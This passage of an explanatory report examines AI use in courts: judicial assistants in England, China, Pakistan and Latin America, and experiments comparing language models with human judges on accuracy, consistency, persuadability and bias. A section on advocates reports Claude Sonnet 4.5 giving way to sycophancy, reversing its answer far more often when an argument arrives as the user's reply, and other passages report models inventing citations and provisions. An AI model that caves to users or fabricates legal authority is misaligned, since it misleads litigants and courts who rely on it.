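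In June 2026 the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales (Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026)). They will summarise documents, research precedents, manage case files and identify cases ready for trial. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the Ministry of Justice promised to test them in "highly controlled" environments first and said AI would play no role in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, wanted clear guidance and warned against using the tools as a substitute for judges and experienced lawyers.

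The ministry's assurance is easiest to accept for managing files, but harder for writing summaries, because a summary that leaves something out can sway a ruling. Using AI to identify cases ready for trial could also affect how long a defendant waits in prison for a hearing.

### Checking and editing a finished judgment

Birss gives Copilot his judgments only after he has finished writing them. He asks it to find internal inconsistencies, considers its suggestions and rejects some. He calls the tool "remarkably effective" and has clarified the wording of several drafts as a result. "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," he told a London conference in May 2026 (Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026)). He acknowledged that clerks and assistants can do the same checks, but said AI takes seconds.

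In the deposit claim, such a check might reveal that one paragraph puts the tenant's departure in March and another in May. It would be less useful for finding out whether the carpet was worn out, because a judgment can be consistent and still wrong.

English judges also use AI to help anonymise judgments, particularly in family cases. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the tool suggests what to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Names are easy to remove, but it is harder to prevent "jigsaw identification", where several harmless details together reveal who someone is. For example, a neighbour might recognise a family from the mention of a small village, a father's unusual job and the date of a car accident. Some judges told Birss that the tool had found combinations like this that were not obvious things to redact. The judge still has to read the final version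 as carefully as before, because a missed detail could expose a child.

### Summaries and research

Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals in the UK, disclosed in a published decision that he had used AI. The case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), involved eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. McNall had to decide only which documents HMRC, the tax authority, should hand over. He ordered it to search again and disclose documents in four categories, but refused to order disclosure of a fifth, which included its communications with foreign tax authorities.

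McNall used Copilot mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He said the case suited this approach because both sides had argued in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He also said he alone had weighed the arguments and framed the order.

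This disclosure is unusually useful because the parties can see what the tool did and why the judge thought it was safe. But the judge did not mark which passages of the decision began as AI summaries, so a party who suspected that a summary had left out an argument would have to compare the decision with the original submissions.

In 2023, Birss disclosed that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. According to New Law Journal's *AI enthusiast Birss at the helm* (2025), he was the first UK judge to admit using the chatbot this way. Birss already knew what the paragraph should say, so he could check it from his own knowledge. A judge asking about an unfamiliar area would have to check the answer against the sources instead. Birss's disclosure came before the first official AI guidance for English judges, which appeared that December.

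In the United States, the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the survey, uses AI to create case timelines and draft rulings. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is piloting a specialist tool called Learned Hand. An article in the journal Judicature gives an American judge's account of testing AI on summaries of evidence and draft findings of fact. Delegating findings of fact is much more consequential than delegating a timeline, because they often settle who wins.

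### A drafting system step by step

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen use AI at almost every stage of a case. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched its system in June 2024, and by the end of that year the city's courts had used it in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

If the tenant had sued there, the system would first have analysed the parties' documents, picked out the facts and disputed issues, and retrieved the relevant law and similar cases from a database run by China's Supreme People's Court. At hearings, it records what both sides say and checks for ambiguities as they speak. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, said it had found inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates in one dispute, which prompted her to ask about them. She credited this with resolving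 the case in a single hearing.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes the Shenzhen court as arguably the first in the world to generate judicial opinions systematically with a language model. Liu and Li observed that the judge makes an initial decision before the model writes the reasoning, then revises the draft into the final judgment. The draft follows the Supreme People's Court's templates, and the software proofreads it. A full Chinese judgment identifies the parties, finds the facts, gives the reasoning and states the result. Zhao Juhua, the court's president, said that judges review and modify what the AI produces, make the ruling and bear responsibility for it.

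Judges may also need to correct the material that goes into a draft. The Shanghai High People's Court's procurement document for its digital court requires software that automatically extracts the key elements of a case, shows judges the rules it uses to extract them, and lets judges edit the elements. If the software records a twelve-year-old carpet as two years old, correcting that entry is safer than relying on the judge to notice its effects in a long, fluent draft.

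Liu and Li describe the Shenzhen tool as drafting reasons for an outcome that the judge has already chosen. The software can still influence that choice without proposing an outcome, because it may have identified the main issues, selected the precedents and suggested what to ask before the judge decides.

### Systems that propose the outcome

Another Chinese court seems to have let AI go further and propose the outcome of a case. At the Kunshan People's Court, near Shanghai, Judge Zhao Yating heard a dispute over whether a property management company had met its safety duties. CGTN (2025) reports that after the hearing she generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with a single click. She said that the language still needed work but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". This suggests that the tool proposed the outcome, since she would have had little reason to praise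 it for one she had supplied. The report doesn't prove this, because CGTN, a state broadcaster, does not explain what she entered before the click.

Kunshan is part of the city of Suzhou, whose intermediate court tried drafting with generative AI in 2023. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* lists the first uses as disputes over financial loans, labour and housing leases. These are common cases, and many follow a pattern, as disputes over a tenant's deposit probably do.

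Chinese criminal courts have software, such as the 206 System, that analyses facts, standardises checks on evidence and proposes a sentencing range, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. The judge can still choose a sentence outside that range.

*JUSTICE* (2026) describes a research prototype that receives the facts of a case and writes the whole judgment, including the result. Its developers thought that earlier systems lacked a step that human judges take before they write, which is to reach a preliminary view. So their model searches for the law, forms a preliminary judgment and then writes. The Shenzhen court follows the same order, but there a judge forms the preliminary view.

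Latin American courts and prosecutors use both approaches. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA in December 2024, a generative tool that drafts both headnotes for judges' opinions and reports on the history of a case. In Argentina, the Buenos Aires city prosecutor's office has used a system called Prometea since 2017. It matches a new file with earlier ones, proposes a solution and drafts the legal opinion that the prosecutor sends to the city's highest court. Prometea predates today's language models, and the opinions it drafts advise the court but do not bind it.

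### Why it matters who decides first

A judge who decides a case before asking AI for a draft is exposed to different mistakes from a judge who sees the draft first. Suppose one judge reads the deposit file, decides that the tenant should get £1,050 back and then asks for a draft. A second judge opens the file and finds a draft that already awards £1,050.

The first judge risks having a bad decision made to look like a good one. If the judge overlooked an inventory showing that the carpet was new, a language model told to justify the result would probably still do so fluently, and the judge may take the quality of the writing as a sign that the decision was right. Liu and Li argue that this process could amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. Liu told the HKU Bulletin (2025) that "it's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", and this ease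 might make judges reflect less. However, an experiment he and Li ran with real judges produced mixed evidence.

The second judge risks adopting the tool's mistake. With a draft already on the screen, a judge will naturally look for errors in it rather than work out what the answer should be. If the tool missed the inventory, nothing in the draft will point to it. The judge will find it only by reading the file, which takes the time the draft was supposed to save.

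Deciding first seems safer to me than starting with a proposed outcome, because at least one person has then considered the case without seeing the tool's answer. A judge with a provisional view can also ask the tool for the strongest argument against it. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), a University of Cologne study of AI in Chinese criminal cases, suggests requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult AI. A court could enforce this by having the judge record a provisional result before the software releases a draft, although a judge in a hurry could record a guess.

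Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding first, however good AI becomes, because judges remain accountable. I am less sure. Although accountability gives judges a reason to be careful, those with heavy caseloads also have a reason to start from whatever draft is available. Liu later wrote about this risk. In *Guidelines for the Use of AI Agents in the Judiciary*, written for a group that included the Shenzhen court, Meng and Liu (2026) warn that software that can plan and carry out tasks by itself could leave core judicial powers "hollowed out".

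Records from Pakistan show that judges use a chatbot both before and after they reach a decision. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave trial judges JudgeGPT, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and then classified the judges' prompts. Nearly 60% asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order without much input. Judges seldom asked it to criticise their reasoning.

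Judges who had learned to use JudgeGPT in a six-lecture course were more likely to ask it for help carrying out a decision they had already made than judges who had access to it but took only a general course on technology and law. So deciding before consulting the tool is partly a habit that courts can teach.

### What senior UK judges would hand over

In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three focus groups with 12 UK judges for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. Five sat in the Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the county court. The judges would readily let AI handle routine applications for more time, proofreading, bulk administration and versions of judgments written for children. They also hoped it could help with case files too large for anyone to read, but several had tried AI and found that it invented citations or wrote summaries that reversed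 what a case had decided.

The judges disagreed more about judgments. Supreme Court justices generally write their own, and most of those in the study did not want help with the reasoning. One judge complained that English judgments are too long because three-quarters of the text sets out facts, statutes and arguments. This judge would let AI write that part and then add the decision personally. Another was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by reading the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. That judge would then see the AI's answer before deciding, like the judge who opens the deposit file and finds £1,050 already there.

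The judges disagreed about using AI for fact-finding, depending on the court they sat in. On appeal, where the trial judge has already found the facts, restating them is "extremely tedious" and a good job for a machine. At a trial, the facts may depend on who is telling the truth. A judge who mostly hears such cases in the county court put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary".

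The judges' views also depended on the stakes. One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether someone goes to prison or loses their children. Another thought society might insist that humans decide whether to take children into care, even if AI did it better. But one judge considered human involvement a drawback in most sentencing for minor offences, because individual preferences make sentences inconsistent.

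Some of these objections will weaken as the tools improve. The judges were describing the tools of 2025, and developers can reduce the number of invented citations. But better software does not resolve the objection about children. Several judges said that losing parties need to feel that another person has heard them before they can accept the result and move on.

Twelve judges are too few to represent the whole judiciary, and only one of them sat in the county court, where a deposit claim would go. Solovey and colleagues cite a representative survey of Portuguese judges that found a similar pattern, in which judges were enthusiastic about AI clerks but wary of robot judges.

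### Time saved and cases resolved

The Shenzhen court reports the most dramatic figures, but it is praising a system it built itself. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that the time to prepare a document fell from an hour to under five minutes. From July to September 2024, the first full quarter with the system, the city's courts resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than a year earlier. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. The national average in 2024 was 354, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026).

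These figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI. The court published no comparison with similar judges who lacked the system, and other things were changing. In that first quarter, cases resolved per judge rose by 48.5%, while the total rose by 31%. Unless the court counted the two differently, about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work, so each would have had to resolve more cases with or without AI. Resolving 744 cases a year also means resolving about three every working day. Many will have been simple, but that pace leaves little time to revise a draft.

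There is even less evidence from England. Ministers believe the Crown Court assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation, but they had only just announced the trial when they said so.

A UK judge in the focus groups imagined an experiment in which half the judges received AI help and half did not. Mehmood and colleagues have since run a similar experiment in Pakistan, randomly assigning 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The largest group, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and the course on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and the general course, and 182 took only the general course.

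Districts where more judges had received the tool and the targeted training in March 2024 resolved more cases by the end of that year. A district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise. The researchers also used a GPT model to compare pairs of judgments, one written before the course and one written after it by the same judge. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59% of pairs for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample chose the same judgment as the model in about 71% of pairs.

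This evidence is much better than Shenzhen's, but such a large effect is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced a 6.3% rise for the whole district, each of them must have resolved roughly 30% more cases, unless their colleagues benefited too. Yet judges with the targeted training sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. The caseload data also cover whole districts and only one year after the training began, so something else in those districts in 2024 could account for part of the gain.

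The researchers built JudgeGPT themselves, though they registered their plans in advance and took the caseload figures from official records. The appeals they counted went to other judges in the district courts. It will take several more years to find out how often higher courts overturn the judgments.

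## How accurately and consistently language models decide cases

The experiment in Pakistan counted resolved cases and appeals, but neither count shows whether the judges decided correctly. Testing a language model as a judge requires correct decisions to compare its answers with, and many disputes have no agreed answer. Suppose the tenant in the deposit claim did stain the carpet, which was already eight years old. One judge might allow the landlord £200 of the £800 and another £300, and an appeal court would probably let either award stand.

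Researchers could score a model against real court decisions, but a high score would then mean that the model agrees with judges, including when they are mistaken. Published judgments are also a poor sample because, as Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI*, most disputes settle or end without a published opinion, and published opinions leave out the evidence and usually some of the written argument. The model's training text may also have included the judgment, in which case the model could repeat the result without analysing the case.

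Experiments with invented or altered cases avoid these problems. The researchers write the facts and choose the law, so they know which result the law supports, and they can change one detail at a time to see what affects the decision. But each experiment tests only one case.

### A war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn designed an experiment of this kind for human judges. Thirty-one US federal judges took part in the original 2016 study, and 91 law students took part in a 2024 repeat. Participants played appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported forces that committed them. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the war effort.

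Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent (an earlier decision of the tribunal) and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent under which specific direction was unnecessary, so the conviction should stand, while others received one that required it, so the conviction should be overturned. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's conduct after the war should not affect whether he was guilty, so a judge who follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the man's character.

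Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, in OpenAI's version of May 2024. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so they had the model summarise both first. It received the agreed facts, the statute and both sides' written arguments in full. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, which produced 100 decisions. The differences they report between the groups imply these results:

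| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students who upheld it | GPT-4o runs that upheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when the precedent pointed to reversal. The defendant's character made no statistically significant difference to its decisions. The judges upheld 93% of convictions for the unsympathetic defendant and 56% for the sympathetic one. They also upheld more convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal than when it supported conviction. The students, like GPT-4o, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

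The gap between GPT-4o and the judges comes mostly from the first row of the table, where the judges' 40% means four people out of ten. GPT-4o also upheld three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal, so the students responded more strongly to the precedent than the model did. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards upholding convictions, since most real appeals fail and the training text reflects that. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so judges could depart from it without breaking any rule.

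All three groups wrote a paragraph of reasons. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its paragraphs, and the judges in 61%. No judge mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it evidently affected their decisions. Three judges entered a decision that contradicted their reasons, which GPT-4o never did. However, the judges had only an hour to read a long file.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's later good works in its reasons but dismissed them. When they told it to think like a legal realist, who believes that judges also weigh morality and policy, it still upheld the conviction and added policy reasons. The defendant's character affected the results only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar. According to the paper, it then supported convicting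 the sympathetic defendant more than the unsympathetic one, the opposite of the judges' pattern.

GPT-4o is now obsolete, but later models mostly gave similar results. Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with different models and settings, and in 12 the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Across the four versions, it differed from the judges by an average of about 60 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout, however, favoured the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4.1 was the only model whose decisions were closer to the judges', and its results depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. It tended to follow the precedent at a temperature of 1.0 and to decide against it at 0.7.

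### A car accident under a rule or a standard

Few judges hear war crimes appeals, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the exercise with an ordinary car accident case. It took the case from an experiment Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

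How a court chooses which state's law to apply depends on where the case is heard. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They made eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy, using details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer.

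GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, 25 for each version, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Other models did worse than GPT-5, and two were no better than the judges.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
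| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Posner and Saran ran these tests by about the end of 2025, and developers have since released stronger models. The two best models in the table were also the newest, so the low scores further down are mainly of historical interest.

A perfect score could mean that GPT-5's training data included descriptions of the experiment. Posner and Saran checked by asking the model to name the academic project behind the materials. It could not, and several times it confidently credited the wrong scholar.

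Posner and Saran are more doubtful about the judges' score than about the model's. They think South Dakota's standard allows a court to look beyond where the parties lived, so some of the "errors" may be legitimate uses of discretion. If so, the only clear test is Wyoming's rule, which 10 of 13 judges followed (77% of a very small group). But of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 made the plain legal mistake of considering where the parties lived at the time of the trial rather than at the time of the accident. They might have caught that mistake in a real case, since in the experiment they had 50 minutes and no clerk or colleagues to consult.

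### Whether following the law makes a better judge

On one reading, these results show that a model can be a better judge than a person, because it applies the law made by the legislature and higher courts. Parties can predict the outcome and plan around it. They can also appeal against a legal reason stated in the judgment, but not against a judge's unspoken sympathy. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk much better than the judges did, and using it could cut jailing by an estimated 41.9% with no increase in crime. However, it was not a language model, and few legal disputes can be decided by predicting one measurable event.

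The opposing view comes from legal realism. Rules are general, and applying one to a particular case is sometimes absurd or cruel. Posner and Saran argue that judges who bend the rule in such cases help keep the law acceptable to the public. They cite the students' results as support, arguing that nobody would replace experienced judges with students. Posner asked his audience in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

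The model's resemblance to students gives little reason to think that it decided this particular appeal badly. Students are unqualified to be judges because they lack experience of running a hearing, questioning witnesses and seeing how orders affect people, not because they follow precedent too faithfully. A written exercise tests none of that experience.

The damages cap is better evidence for the realist view. The judges in the car accident case applied the cap 31% of the time, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. The difference was too small to be conclusive with only 61 judges, but Posner and Saran suggest that judges found it unjust to compensate a disfigured woman for only a third of her losses. Two judges in Wyoming openly cited a public policy exception. In 2019, soon after the experiment, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the state's cap because it violated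 the right to a jury trial. GPT-5 applied the cap every time the law in the experiment required it.

Wisdom is much harder to see in the war crimes results. Horvat's regret came after the crimes and does not affect whether he aided them, although Posner and Saran allow that a judge might treat remorse as a sign of what he had intended. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so the experiment cannot distinguish mercy for a repentant man from prejudice against a Serb. Statistics on how often judges depart from a rule may not show whether their reasons were good or bad.

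Posner and Saran suggest that models follow the rules so strictly because they learn from judgments, which present decisions as the product of law even when something else influenced the judge. If that is right, training on more judgments would not teach a model when judges make exceptions, because judges seldom write down those other influences.

### Whether the better advocate wins

Both of Posner and Saran's experiments kept the quality of the arguments nearly fixed. In a real court, one side often has the better lawyer. A judge must be open to persuasion, or a hearing would be pointless, but should not simply side with the more skilful speaker. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026, Suttle and Lillis measured how much models acting as judges depend on the quality of the advocate.

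The researchers used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then acted as judges. Each received a summary of the facts, the legal question and two opposing arguments from different advocates, and named a winner. There were about 24,000 trials.

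Because each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, a judge that ignored the quality of argument should choose each one about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from half. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other, the score is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 contests scores (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

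Every configuration was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% of the time before the least affected judge and over 90% before the most affected, DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model. When the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged that pairing, the stronger advocate won roughly 66% to 79% of the time.

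A low score isn't necessarily good. The lowest belonged to GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, one of the weakest models in the study. Suttle and Lillis explain that a model acting as judge can resist persuasion because it has reached a stable answer, or because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones and chooses almost at random. To distinguish these cases, they had each model answer without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite side only. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 11%. The large models' low scores therefore seem to come from stable answers, and GPT-5-nano's from choosing almost at random.

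In this second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when it saw only the new argument, but in 55% to 66% when the conversation also contained its own earlier answer and the argument arrived as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. With two opposing advocates, there is no single user to agree with, but a judge who argues with a model's draft could trigger the same behaviour.

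Advocates won at least partly on legal content rather than on prose alone. When the researchers gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, although usually by a small margin. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both preferred GPT-5.1's most often, as the models did. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the models consistently found it the least persuasive, so the models were probably also responding to features that the graduates thought unimportant. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

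Nobody has tested human judges on these 15 cases with the same pairs of arguments. Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, so the study doesn't show whether a 60% or 70% win rate is worse than what litigants already face.

### Repeated runs, rewordings and different models

A litigant would expect the same facts, law and arguments to produce the same result every time. Early models often gave inconsistent answers to hard questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all now obsolete, on 500 disputes drawn from real cases. When asked the identical question about who should win, each model sometimes named different winners, even with the temperature at 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible.

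Later results suggest that consistency depends on the model and the difficulty of the case. GPT-5 chose the same law every time in each version of the car accident case, including when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment. On Suttle and Lillis's harder appeals, with no arguments from either side, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 95% to 97% of the time, while Magistral Small, an open model from Mistral, did so 71% of the time.

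Changing the order of the parties had a larger effect. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two sides swapped, which should make no difference in law. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% with GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning. They conclude that order matters for all the models. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers otherwise hardly varied, but it is less certain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When given no arguments, Gemini departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs, so two of its runs could disagree about 11% of the time even if the order stayed the same.

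Rewording a request can also change the answer. *JudgeSense* (April 2026) gave 25 models the same request in different words, and agreement fell on all four tasks. The models were grading pieces of text, not deciding lawsuits, so the result is only indirect evidence about courts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found models unstable on a question closer to legal work, the ordinary meaning of a word in a statute or contract.

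A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (September 2026), a study of contract reading, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers to a repeated question in 6 of 90 cases under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another. The study also separated answers that were always right from answers that were always wrong, because a simple count of agreement would not distinguish them. In an extreme example from the car accident case, GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard in every run and broke Wyoming's rule in every run, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived.

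Two models can each be consistent and still disagree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 answers from five models on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not judging cases, and both are now old. But a court that bought one of them would also have adopted its approach to contracts, probably without any official having chosen that approach.

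Human judges are inconsistent too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) collects some of the best-known evidence. A 2011 study found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that much of this pattern arose because cases did not reach the judges in random order. A 2018 study found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

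The 61 judges in the car accident experiment disagreed with each other far more than repeated runs of GPT-5 did, even if the parole finding is wrong. The comparison is not quite fair, because the judges were different people, while 200 runs of one model are more like one judge deciding the case 200 times. No study here had the same judge decide the same case twice.

When judges disagree, some litigants lose cases that another judge would have decided in their favour, but the conflicting decisions alert appeal courts to the problem. If a model makes the same mistake in every case, appeal courts don't get that warning because its decisions don't conflict.

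### Bias between litigants

Of these experiments, the sympathy tests come closest to testing for bias between groups. Versions of the car accident case differed in the parties' jobs, personal circumstances and inherited wealth, and none of the eight models showed a significant effect. That is encouraging, but the descriptions changed several details at once, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The experiment also did not vary the parties' race or sex, so a court would need to test for those biases separately.

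Other results point to less familiar kinds of bias. GPT-4o's tendency to uphold convictions would favour whoever won in the lower court. A preference for the first or last argument could consistently favour one side, because court papers usually present the claimant first. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, chose the first party in only 35% of the trials that tested order. If the tenant is always the claimant in deposit claims, a court using such a model to decide them would unintentionally rule against tenants more often than it should.

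Persuadable AI judges could favour wealthier litigants. A landlord with 50 flats can pay for a good lawyer or a better AI model, while the tenant may write the claim alone. When large models judged cases in Suttle and Lillis's study, the gap between the best and worst advocate was enough to raise an even chance of winning to roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. The tenant could narrow the gap by using a capable model to draft the claim, since the strongest advocate in that study was a model.

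### Contested evidence and live witnesses

In all these experiments, the models received facts that somebody else had already settled. The war crimes appeal came with a statement of agreed facts and the trial court's judgment. In the car accident case, an earlier judge had made the findings. OpenAI's o1 model wrote Suttle and Lillis's summaries by condensing appeal judges' opinions into three paragraphs of facts for each case. By that stage, judges had decided whom to believe and which details were relevant.

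GPT-4o misstated a settled fact in two of the 21 runs in which it reached the wrong result in the car accident case. In one, it wrote that the parties had not shared a home state at the time of the accident, when the file said they had. One of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice also misstated a fact. Posner and Saran found no such errors in GPT-5's opinions, which suggests that newer models can report a clear file accurately. Reporting a file is much easier than deciding whether the people quoted in it are telling the truth.

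Suppose the landlord in the deposit claim says the blind worked when the tenant moved in, and the tenant says it was already broken. The inventory doesn't mention the blind. A judge at a hearing can ask the tenant why they never reported the fault, notice that the landlord's answer has changed since the written statement, and order the landlord to produce the repair invoices. The model couldn't ask questions or request documents in any of the experiments. It received a fixed file and returned an answer, so the results don't measure how well it would identify missing evidence.

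The models also did not watch or listen to any witnesses. A transcript records a witness's words but not the pause before them or a glance at a relative in the public seats. Missing these signs might put a model at a disadvantage. It might also remove a source of error, because judges may overrate such signs and a nervous honest witness can look like a liar. These experiments cannot show which is true, because the human judges in them saw no witnesses either.

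A useful test would need disputes where the researchers knew what had happened. They could stage an event, have some witnesses lie about it under questioning, and compare the findings of judges who watched the hearing, judges who read the transcript and models that read the transcript. GPT-5's perfect score came from a case in which nobody disputed the facts, so until someone runs such a test, there is no estimate of how often the model would believe the wrong person about the blind.

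## Whether reasons drafted by AI can be the judge's reasons

Most experiments with language models as judges measure the results the models reach. A court also owes the parties reasons, and a judgment can award the right sum on a ground that the judge never considered. Reasons explain the result to the losing party, discipline the judge, make an appeal possible and develop the law. An AI draft serves some of these purposes better than others.

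### Testing a draft against each purpose

A language model can explain a result to the losing party clearly and at length, which a county court judge with ten more cases that day may not manage. But a clear explanation can still mislead if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain refused requests, points out that when several independent grounds each justify a refusal, fixing only the one in the explanation does not change the result. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and official advice is that listing more than four is unlikely to help. A lender can follow that advice and still not tell the applicant everything they must fix to succeed next time.

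Of the purposes of giving reasons, disciplining the judge's thinking is the one most at risk from AI drafting. While writing that a carpet was worn out, a judge may notice that the file contains no evidence of its age, and may change the result. The judge loses that chance if a model writes the paragraph. To keep the discipline, the judge would have to write out the findings and grounds before asking for a draft.

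*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using an AI model to check whether a judge's decision fits the trend of past cases, which would make it harder for the judge to pick a result first and justify it afterwards. The check might catch an unusual outcome, but it would miss an ordinary outcome reached for a bad reason.

A well-organised draft is easier for an appeal court to review, provided that its content is as good as its form. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models attempted the judgment-writing task in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. The examiners found misplaced reasoning and citations of nonexistent provisions, yet GPT-4.1's work looked at first glance like an authentic judicial document. These models are old and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but an appeal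 court still cannot judge from good formatting whether the reasoning is sound.

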